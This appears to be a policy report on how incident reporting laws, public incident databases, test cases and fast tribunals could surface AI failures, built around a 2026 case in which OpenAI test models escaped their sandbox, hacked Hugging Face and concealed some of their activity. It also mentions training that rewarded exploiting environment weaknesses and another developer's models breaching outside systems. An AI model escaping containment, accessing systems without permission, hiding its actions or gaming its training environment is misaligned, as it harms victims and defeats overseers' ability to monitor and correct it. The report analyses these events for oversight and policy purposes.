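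In the testing example, the developer would then have to run the $1 million test regardless of what it expected a jury to do with the result. It might still choose a test that was unlikely to find anything, so the independent experts would need enough access and skill to notice. If the developer found the fault and ignored it, injured people could use the test report in court, unless the legislature had made it privileged.

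## Incident databases and mandatory incident reports

Companies, officials and bystanders can report an AI failure without suing anyone. A report can come within days and describe a near miss that would never be grounds for a lawsuit. Whether developers learn from it depends on what it must contain and who may read it.

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which started in 2020. Anyone can submit a news story or other public account of harm or near harm, and editors decide whether to accept it and which event it belongs to. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor. Its software finds events in the news and sorts them into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. Neither collection sets a reporting deadline, because both rely on accounts that have already been published. The entries are public, but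 developers don't have to respond to them.

These collections can still help a developer decide what to test. If 20 entries describe chatbots recommending dangerous doses of medicine, a company building a medical chatbot has 20 cases to try on it. But news stories seldom include the model version or system prompt, so the developer usually has to work out the cause itself. The collections also leave out failures that never became known outside the company where they happened.

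### What the law requires

Mandatory reports could fill that gap, because the developer has to make them. Four sets of rules matter most:

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office | In force since January 2026 |
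| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risk | New office in the state's financial regulator | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | In force, with EU enforcement since August 2026 |
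| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities | Probably little effect yet |

California's deadline is short, but few events trigger it. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes death or injury.
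- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behavior.

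New York uses the same definition, but New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to report within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery. A company therefore cannot delay reporting in New York by prolonging its investigation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the law takes effect in January.

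Both reports need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public cannot obtain them through a records request. California's emergency office must review each report it receives and may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the reporting rules do not require the office to investigate or to warn other developers. New York's office has similar discretion and must consider notifying the state's attorney general.

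The states will publish only an annual summary, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. These summaries may not teach other developers much, because there are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough for an engineer to use might reveal which company it described. The states must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

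California's other reporting duty may prove more useful. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, normally every three months, even if no accident has occurred. They file these summaries and their incident reports through the same portal, where the public can also report incidents confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

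The European rules cover more kinds of harm. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports are much closer to what an engineer would need than California's short statement, although they go to officials and not to other companies.

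Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical care. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, and it must not change the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities. That would make it easier to show in a lawsuit what an old model did. Once notified, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. The article was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, until December 2027 for most of them. Without those rules, the article covers very little.

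### How aviation learns from near misses

In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots about the approach but had no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can describe anything they thought was unsafe. NASA's analysts read each report, alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards, remove names and identifying details, and add many of the reports to a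 public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

A similar scheme for AI could let an engineer report that an agent had escaped from a test environment, and could warn every other developer that week. Removing a pilot's name usually hides who made a report, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots. But a detailed account of a failure at a frontier developer would often reveal which company it was, so an AI scheme would have to protect companies and employees even if they could be identified. The narrow legal privilege proposed earlier is one way to do this.

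Frontier AI has no system quite like this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. But the members decide what to share, and companies outside the group may never learn of it.

### One breach and many channels

The company that OpenAI's escaped models hacked in July 2026 was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the available channels eventually dealt with the breach in some way:

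| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after first disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 0 |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 5 |
| August 3 | 15 states demand answers from OpenAI | 18 |
| August 10 | A California official says SB 53 did not require a report | 25 |
| August 24 | Alabama announces a subpoena | 39 |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 41 |
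| October 14 | Eight states sue OpenAI, and news breaks of the EU's inquiry | 90 |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that formal EU investigations may be near | 141 |

The first public warning came from the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had told law enforcement but did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified the model as one of its own five days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Neither disclosure resulted from an AI reporting law. A company with weaker security might not have noticed the intrusion, and the public might have heard about it much later or not at all.

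At a hearing in August, a deputy director of California's emergency office said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore oversimplifies when it says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

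*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) offers a better explanation. Three of the law's four categories require kinds of actual harm that did not occur here. The fourth requires deception, which is hard to define, and a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to show when nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the law arguably did not apply, but noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

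Evidence on that point came out in late August, 16 days after the California official gave his answer, when METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the models had concealed some of their activity. A basic flaw in the law's design is that the developer has to decide whether an event was deceptive and signaled a catastrophic risk before it owes the state a report, but often nobody can answer those questions without an investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report whenever an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as hacking, or revealed a security failure. They accept that such a law would cover many more events, and they would keep initial reports short and deadlines relaxed for all but the most severe.

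A broader reporting duty might have been most useful before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team had seen models reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised another alarm on June 27. Staff investigated that alarm and let the test continue. If OpenAI had owed California a report within 15 days of the first discovery, it would have filed one by mid-June, about a month before anyone outside the company knew of a problem. Writing it might have alerted someone senior enough to stop the test.

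But the report would have gone to a state office with no duty to pass it on, so Hugging Face would probably have heard nothing. In aviation, NASA would have turned this kind of event into an alert.

### Europe, the states and the outside investigators

OpenAI's duty to report in Europe is also uncertain. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that Article 55 applies once a company has placed a model on the market, but OpenAI says that an internal research model carried out most of the breach. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, also took part, so Article 55 could still apply.

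The European Commission can also question companies directly. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three other organizations during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes that report, the AI Office sent the two companies formal questions because it thought the documents they had volunteered were not enough. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

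Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still reading the companies' answers in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers events during testing, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk. Even if the companies win that argument, they have already had to answer questions that no American reporting law required them to answer.

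American state officials also sought information early. Thirteen days after OpenAI admitted its role, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a letter from 15 states, which told the company to preserve its documents. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena, which legally demands information without the state having to sue first.

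Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed the October 14 suits seven weeks after OpenAI published its technical report. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states share lawyers, and that their complaints contain large identical passages and rely on OpenAI's admissions about the breach. Another developer could therefore learn little about the breach from the complaints beyond what OpenAI had already published.

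The suits could still reveal more, particularly Iowa's, because it includes a count on agent testing. OpenAI (2026) said in July that METR and Redwood Research would assess how its models behaved. Mission Local reports that the two groups could examine only June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Iowa's lawyers, who have made no such agreement, can ask for the emails from late May and question the staff who let the test continue, though the answers may take years to become public.

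### Crash reports and the *Benavides* verdict

Cars allow a longer comparison between lawsuits and incident reports, because American regulators and courts have both dealt with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road.

In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. More than six years later, on August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found in *Benavides v. Tesla* that Autopilot had a defective design and that Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

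In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report serious crashes in which a driver-assistance or self-driving system had been on within 30 seconds of impact. Companies had to file a first report within one day of learning of a crash, until NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025. NHTSA publishes much of the data. The first batch covered about ten months and included 392 crashes with driver-assistance systems, 273 of which involved Teslas.

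NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after 11 crashes at scenes with emergency vehicles. The reporting order gave NHTSA a steady supply of further cases, though it did not start the investigation, since most of the 11 crashes came before it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers and extra checks on the use of Autopilot away from the highways it was designed for. The lawyers in *Benavides* complained of much the same weaknesses, but the jury did not rule until about 20 months after the recall.

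That gives the regulator a clear advantage, but a smaller one than a one-day deadline suggests. The recall came almost 30 months after the reporting order, about as long as the median federal case takes to reach trial. NHTSA received the reports quickly but then had to find a pattern, establish that the design was at fault and persuade Tesla to act. Another federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board, had recommended in 2017 that carmakers stop drivers from using such systems on unsuitable roads. The board can investigate crashes but cannot order a recall, and Tesla did not adopt the recommendation.

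The reports were also useful after the recall. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. A jury does not check whether a product improved after the verdict. That October, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system after four reported crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

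The trial uncovered details that the crash reports did not contain. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find, and the jurors heard how the company had designed and advertised Autopilot. Tesla has claimed that the descriptions of what happened in its crash reports are confidential, so the published versions omit them. Engineers at other companies can see from the published reports that a Tesla crashed on a given road in a given month, but often not why.

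### What the counts leave out

The first batch does not show whether Autopilot was the most dangerous system. Tesla had many more cars on the road with such a system than most rivals did, and the companies did not have to report how many miles drivers had covered with it switched on. AI incident reports have the same weakness. If one developer reports 10 incidents in a billion conversations and another reports four in 100 million, the second will look safer in a list of incident counts even though its rate is four times as high.

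Companies also differ in how many of their incidents they detect. Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company automatically, while some rivals may hear of a crash only when a customer complains. Even so, NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that police record. Detection rates could differ more among AI developers. Suppose one developer's agents break out of their limits 50 times a year and its monitoring catches 80% of these events, while another's do so 200 times and its monitoring catches 10%. The first developer would report 40 incidents and the second 20. A regulator that punished companies for high counts would punish the first developer more, even though it had fewer incidents and better monitoring.

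Some reports are late or leave out the most important fact. In 2025, NHTSA began to examine why Tesla had filed many crash reports months after the crashes. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid penalties over this. Cruise had disclosed the crash itself, so a deadline alone would not have exposed the omission.

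Public databases have further problems because nobody with inside knowledge has to check them. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries on the Hugging Face breach. In OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, the software classed the breach as an incident that disrupted critical infrastructure. In OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, which covers the same breach and others, the software classed the events as a hazard on the grounds that there was "no indication of realized harm". The OECD warns readers that the entries do not represent its official views, but a researcher who simply counted the entries would record two events and conclude that one was harmless.

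Press coverage affects which events enter incident databases. Reporters are more likely to write about OpenAI than about a small company, and about a striking escape than about a thousand small errors in benefit decisions. Mission Local notes that Reuters later linked OpenAI to another incident from May that the company had not disclosed. Anyone relying on news stories would have missed it until then.

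Officials could estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose California's office received 30 reports in a year, a public database listed 40 incidents of the same kind, and 12 incidents were on both lists. The database would contain 12 of the office's 30 incidents, or 40%. If it contained the same share of all incidents, the total would be 40 ÷ 0.4, or 100. The true number would probably be higher, because a company is more likely to report an incident that the press has already covered. Because the reports are confidential, only the state could make this comparison, but it could publish the result without naming any company.

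### Have reports changed what developers do?

After the breach, OpenAI paused some work on its models and delayed the release of one called Astra while it reconsidered its safety practices, Axios reported on August 26. But according to Fortune (2026), part of the pause was because OpenAI had found that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself and wanted stronger security first. OpenAI learned about the breach from its own investigation and from Hugging Face, so the pause does not show that an incident report made a difference.

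Other companies' reactions are better evidence. Anthropic and Meta disclosed within weeks that their own models had broken into outside systems during tests. Perhaps OpenAI's admission led them to search their records, or perhaps it made a similar admission less embarrassing. Searching their records would be a safety benefit, since a company cannot fix a failure it has not noticed, but neither explanation would show that they now test their models more safely.

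OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which can teach them to do it again. Any developer that trains agents could check for the same problem. If several did so in September and mentioned OpenAI's report in their internal messages, that would be strong evidence that a voluntary report had changed practice across the industry in weeks, far faster than any court ruling has.

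Much less evidence is available on mandatory reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held California's August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Outsiders cannot tell whether the state has received any reports, because they are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wants a stronger law. This position fits the company's interests, because it has already disclosed its worst known incident and a broader duty would make its rivals do the same.

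To find out whether reports make models safer, researchers would need to know how often the same kind of failure happens afterward and what share of those failures the developer catches. An outside auditor could measure that share by secretly staging escapes and counting how many the company's monitoring flags. Suppose a developer detects 12 real escapes in 10,000 test runs before a competitor publishes a report, and three in 10,000 a year later. If its monitoring caught 80% of the staged escapes the first time and 20% the second, the true number stayed at about 15. If it caught 80% both times, the true number fell from 15 to about four. The auditor would then have to compare the date of the improvement with the date of the report, and ask the engineers what prompted the improvement.

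## Expedited tribunals and faster court procedures

An incident report can reach officials within days, but it does not decide whether a developer was careless or what it must do next. Some courts and tribunals answer such questions in much less than the 30.7 months that the median federal case takes to reach trial. They usually give something up to save time:

| Procedure | Time limit | Time taken | Given up for speed | Whom the result guides |
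|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online small claim (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*) | A general duty to work quickly | 15 months from the chatbot's answer | Oral hearing, technical evidence | Nobody has to follow it |
| British insurance test case | Target of a trial within two months | 7 months from filing to the Supreme Court's ruling | Individual facts and sums owed | English courts and insurers with similar policies |
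| British construction adjudication | 28 days | Most often 29 to 42 days | Time to prepare, a final answer | The two parties |
| Preliminary injunction | None | Often weeks or months | A full look at the evidence | Mainly the parties |
| Fast-tracked trial (*Musk v. OpenAI*) | Trial date set a year ahead | 14 months from the fast-track agreement to the verdict | Some time to prepare | Mainly the parties |

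### A small claim over a chatbot

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved passengers. It answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, even after traveling. The answer linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out claims made after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare, and Air Canada then refused to refund the difference.

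Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's online Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims of up to C$5,000. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees, on February 14, 2024, 460 days after the chatbot's answer.

One tribunal member decided Moffatt v. Air Canada from written submissions, under rules that allow evidence a court might exclude. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, but this did not affect the result, because the member held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

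That reasoning should still apply as models change. A bank that puts a much better chatbot on its website in 2027 could expect the same result if a customer relied on something false the chatbot said. But the bank's engineers could not learn from the ruling why Air Canada's chatbot was wrong or which test would have caught the error.

Air Canada knew about the chatbot's fault a year before the tribunal ruled. Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on February 5, 2023. Three days later, a representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

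Nobody deciding a later case has to follow *Moffatt*. In a dispute over an apartment building, another member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal described its earlier decisions as persuasive but "not binding".

The tribunal used to be much faster. HiiL's *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022) gives a median of 57 days for small claims. In the year to March 2025 the median was 198 days, according to the tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025). New disputes had risen 66% in three years, and the tribunal could not afford to hire enough staff to keep up. An AI tribunal could slow down in the same way, perhaps within weeks, if a popular chatbot developed a fault and thousands of users complained at once.

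Claims about intimate images that someone has shared, or threatened to share, without consent still move quickly, taking a median of 42 days. A case manager helps the victim prepare evidence from the start, and the two sides skip the usual negotiation. The tribunal does not publish most of these decisions, to protect victims' privacy, so outsiders can learn very little from them. An AI tribunal that dealt with private conversations about suicide would face the same conflict between protecting privacy and sharing what it learned, though it could probably describe the fault without identifying the user.

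### The insurance test case

In the spring of 2020, many British businesses claimed on their insurance for income lost in the pandemic, and many insurers refused to pay. Thousands of separate lawsuits might have taken years and produced conflicting answers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat their customers, instead arranged a single case against eight insurers.

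The FCA's business interruption test case took 220 days from filing to final ruling. The FCA sued on June 9, 2020 (High Court, *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd*), and an eight-day trial began on July 20 (CII, *UK FCA business interruption test case overview*, 2020). The High Court gave its judgment on September 15. The Supreme Court heard the appeal in November and issued the final ruling on January 15, 2021 (UK Supreme Court, 2021).

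The two sides settled most of the procedure before anyone sued, in the Financial Conduct Authority's *Business Interruption Insurance Test Case Framework Agreement* (2020). They would agree on facts such as the dates of government measures, and list assumed facts, such as that a business had closed only part of its premises. The judges therefore did not have to hear from thousands of shopkeepers about what had happened to each shop.

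The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also chose the sample of 21 policy types. Its *Supreme Court judgment in FCA’s business interruption insurance test case* says the result could affect 700 types, sold by 60 insurers to 370,000 policyholders. The FCA argued the policyholders' side, and two groups of policyholders also took part. Each party paid its own costs, so nobody risked paying for eight insurers' lawyers.

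A Court of Appeal judge sat at the trial alongside a High Court judge. The losing parties then used a "leapfrog" appeal, which skips the Court of Appeal and goes directly to the Supreme Court.

The agreement also covered settlements, which end most lawsuits before a court can establish a rule. If an insurer settled all its disputes over one of the sample policies, the parties would look for a similar policy to replace it. If they could not find one, the insurer had to keep arguing the case despite having settled. A group of AI developers could agree to a similar clause, so that a family could accept compensation and the court could still decide the legal question.

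The judges were still able to examine the law thoroughly. In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court overruled a 2010 decision on which the insurers had relied. Two justices who had taken part in the earlier case, one as an arbitrator and the other as the judge on appeal, wrote the main judgment.

The Supreme Court mostly sided with the policyholders, but it did not decide how much anyone would receive. Each business still had to show that its own policy covered its loss. Some had to prove that a case of COVID-19 had occurred nearby, and the FCA drafted guidance on how to prove it.

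The result formally bound only the eight insurers on the sample policies. But lower courts in England must follow the Supreme Court's reading of the law, so other insurers with similar policies had little reason to keep fighting.

### Why test cases are rare

Clifford Chance's *English judiciary establishes a specialist court for the financial markets* (2015) explains that English courts generally refuse to answer hypothetical questions. The scheme the FCA used is an exception. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 63AA*, two businesses in the same market can ask a specialist financial court to settle a legal question before either has wronged the other. They must have opposing interests, the question must matter to others, and the market must need an answer immediately.

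Both sides also have to agree to go to court, and this has kept the scheme small. It began in October 2015, and no case had gone through it by June 2017 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2017). A 2024 case about financial products tied to LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark that regulators had abolished, was apparently only the second, according to Slaughter and May's *First English judgment on LIBOR transition*.

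That case was also quick. The High Court's *Sealed order dated 14 June 2024* (2024) moved it into the scheme, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Standard Chartered PLC v Guaranty Nominees Limited* (2024) dates the judgment to October 15, four months later. The scheme seems to work well when people use it, but they have done so about once every four or five years.

### AI questions that would suit a test case

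A test case works best when the facts are simple but the law is difficult. Whether a chatbot is a product would be a good question for one, because the answer would not depend on the version of the model. The parties could describe a companion app, a general assistant, an agent that makes purchases and a model that anyone can download, and ask the court whether product liability covers each one.

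The court could also decide whether a developer must take care to prevent purely financial losses. The assumed facts might include one agent that buys something its user never approved and another that repeatedly breaks into a company's database without damaging it. The procedure would also suit questions about reporting laws. For example, OpenAI and the European Commission could agree on what happened in the Hugging Face breach, then ask a court whether a developer must report an incident involving a model it has never sold.

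Whether GPT-4o caused Adam Raine's death would be a very poor question for a test case, because his parents and OpenAI disagree about the facts and OpenAI holds much of the evidence. Whether a developer tested its system adequately is also hard to decide in a test case, because the answer depends on what the company knew and what each test would have cost. In the United States, judges generally decide whether a company owed someone a duty of care, and juries decide whether it met that duty. An American test case could therefore settle whether a duty existed much more easily than whether the company met it.

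American federal courts cannot answer hypothetical questions, so they would need a real dispute. But they have some ways to get an early answer. In many states, a federal court can ask the state's highest court to settle a point of state law. A federal trial judge can also ask an appeals court to consider an important legal question before the trial.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* took that second route, but the appeal ruling came 19 months after the trial judge's main decision. The insurance case went from its trial judgment to a Supreme Court ruling in four months. The difference suggests that an early appeal saves little time unless the appeal judges treat it as urgent.

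It would also be hard to get developers to agree to a test case. The insurers faced claims from all over the country and a regulator that wanted an answer, whereas an AI company may benefit from delay if Wilf-Townsend is right about reliance interests. The FCA gave the insurers some reassurance by promising to judge their past refusals by the circumstances at the time rather than by the court's later decision. A state attorney general could make a similar promise about penalties to developers that joined a test case. That would be a reasonable trade if it produced a rule years sooner, as long as injured people could still sue for their own losses.

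### Decisions that last until someone challenges them

Building companies in Britain often can't wait years for a court to decide a payment dispute. The *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996* gives either side of a construction contract the right to a quick decision from an adjudicator. The decision binds them until a court, an arbitrator or a later agreement permanently settles the dispute.

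*Right to refer disputes to adjudication* (2006), a section of the act, lets either party start adjudication at any time. Contracts must be designed to have an adjudicator working on the dispute within seven days, and the adjudicator then has 28 days to decide. The adjudicator can take up to 14 more days with consent, and the parties can agree to a longer extension.

Construction adjudication in the United Kingdom usually takes a little longer than 28 days. For *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, Nazzini and Godhe (2024) surveyed 166 people involved in the process. Of these, 16% said a typical case took 28 days, 48% said 29 to 42 days, and 32% said more than 42. Most blamed complexity for longer cases, but 24% blamed the parties' behavior. The organizations that appoint adjudicators received a record 2,264 requests in the year to April 2024, so the system handles many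 disputes quickly.

UK courts support construction adjudication by ordering the loser to comply with the adjudicator's decision, often within weeks. They refuse only if the adjudicator had no authority to decide the dispute or treated one side unfairly. A judge quoted in King's College London's *2022 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom* called adjudication "the only game in town" for most construction disputes.

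Stephensons' *Construction adjudication in the UK* reports that courts fully enforced 77% of the decisions in 219 judgments since October 2011. The judgments cover only decisions that somebody resisted, and a court will enforce a decision that gets the facts wrong if the procedure was fair, so the figure does not measure how often adjudicators were right. Better evidence that people accept the results is that 52% of those surveyed had seen no cases go on to litigation or arbitration.

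Construction adjudicators can also decide many claims from a contract and a few dated letters, an advantage that an AI tribunal would often lack. The most common kind of claim, named by 63% of Nazzini and Godhe's respondents, is the "smash and grab". A builder sends a bill, the customer misses the deadline for disputing it, and the builder demands the full amount whatever the work was worth. An AI tribunal deciding whether a safeguard fails in long conversations would need someone to test it.

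Quick decisions that a court can later reverse could still work for some AI disputes. Suppose a hospital says an update has made its medical chatbot less reliable, and the developer refuses to restore the old version. An adjudicator could order the developer to restore it within six weeks, and a court could reverse the order a year later if the update turned out to be safe. The order would bind only the hospital and the developer. Adjudicators' decisions are normally private, so other hospitals using the chatbot might not hear about the problem.

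A patient hurt by the chatbot could not use this procedure, because the right to use it comes from a contract. Legislators would have to give injured people a separate right to an early decision. Nazzini says people are now discussing adjudication for industries other than construction.

### Ordinary courts in a hurry

A judge needs no new tribunal or statute to issue a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while the lawsuit continues. The party requesting it generally has to show that they are likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and that the order would be fair and in the public interest.

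Anthropic obtained an interim court order in 2026 against the Department of Defense, which had tried to label the company a supply chain risk. Wilf-Townsend calls the relief fast and says that a refusal would have left Anthropic with "a sustained wound" while the lawsuit went on at the usual pace of federal AI cases.

This is good evidence that a court can move quickly on an AI company's case, but weaker evidence that it can do so on AI safety. Anthropic was challenging a decision the government had just made, and the judge could consider whether the government had acted lawfully without finding out how Claude behaves after 500 messages.

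The parents of a dead teenager would find it harder to get an injunction against a chatbot, because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm and the worst harm to their family has already happened. A current user who can show continuing danger, or a state attorney general acting for the public, would probably have a better chance. Any of these plaintiffs would also need solid evidence before discovery begins. A conversation log from the family, together with fresh tests showing that the current chatbot makes the same mistake, might be enough.

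An injunction can also be too broad. A judge worried about a model flattering its users might order the company to withdraw it, even though turning off the model's memory for teenagers would prevent most of the harm. The judge could reduce this risk by asking each side to propose a specific order and explain how to check that the company has obeyed it.

In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused an injunction and offered a faster trial instead. Elon Musk had sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission, and asked the court to stop the company from becoming a for-profit business. Musk and OpenAI agreed to a fast track in March 2025, and in April the judge set a jury trial for spring 2026, according to *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (Tong, 2025).

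The judge kept to that schedule, and the case reached trial faster than her district's median of 29.9 months. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge then dismissed the case, and the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. A test case would have avoided this outcome, because the parties would have agreed in advance on the question they wanted answered.

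The fast track was also too slow to produce a verdict before OpenAI's conversion, which Musk wanted to stop. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made $30 billion of its funding conditional on the conversion happening by the end of 2025, and OpenAI restructured that October, about seven months before the verdict. If Musk had won, the judge would have had to decide whether to undo a change that OpenAI's investors already relied on. For a developer planning its next product, the denial of the injunction in March 2025 was probably the most important ruling in the case.

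### What a tribunal for frontier AI would need

Detailed proposals for an AI safety tribunal are hard to find. Wilf-Townsend suggests rules that would speed up lawsuits and thinks judges should be more willing to rule before they have every fact, but he does not design a new court. Most other critics of slow litigation want an agency, a safe harbor or outside verifiers instead. The existing procedures still suggest what a tribunal might look like.

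An expedited tribunal would probably work best if it made temporary orders, as construction adjudicators do, and left damages to the ordinary courts. Suppose a family files a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged their son to hurt himself. The tribunal's staff would first check whether the current chatbot still does this. If it did, the developer would have a week to hand over the relevant logs, system prompt and safety filter settings, and to give the tribunal's engineers access to the model.

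The engineers could run their tests on the developer's own computers, so the model's weights would never leave the company. Over the next three weeks they might rerun the conversation many times, with and without a stricter filter. Both sides would see the test plan beforehand and could suggest changes. By the sixth week, the tribunal could order the company to use the stricter filter until a court decided the case.

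The tribunal would need this access because a developer might otherwise reveal nothing. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada did not say what the discounted fare would have been, and the tribunal assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline. An AI tribunal could make the same assumption about missing test results, which would discourage developers from hiding them. But if a developer hid them anyway, nobody else would learn why the model had failed.

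A panel could consist of one judge and two engineers. The engineers would know which tests to ask for, though it would be hard to find experts with no ties to the developers. The engineers would also have to tell both sides about any technical opinion that might affect the decision. For example, if one of them thought a filter was easy to add, the developer would need a chance to argue otherwise.

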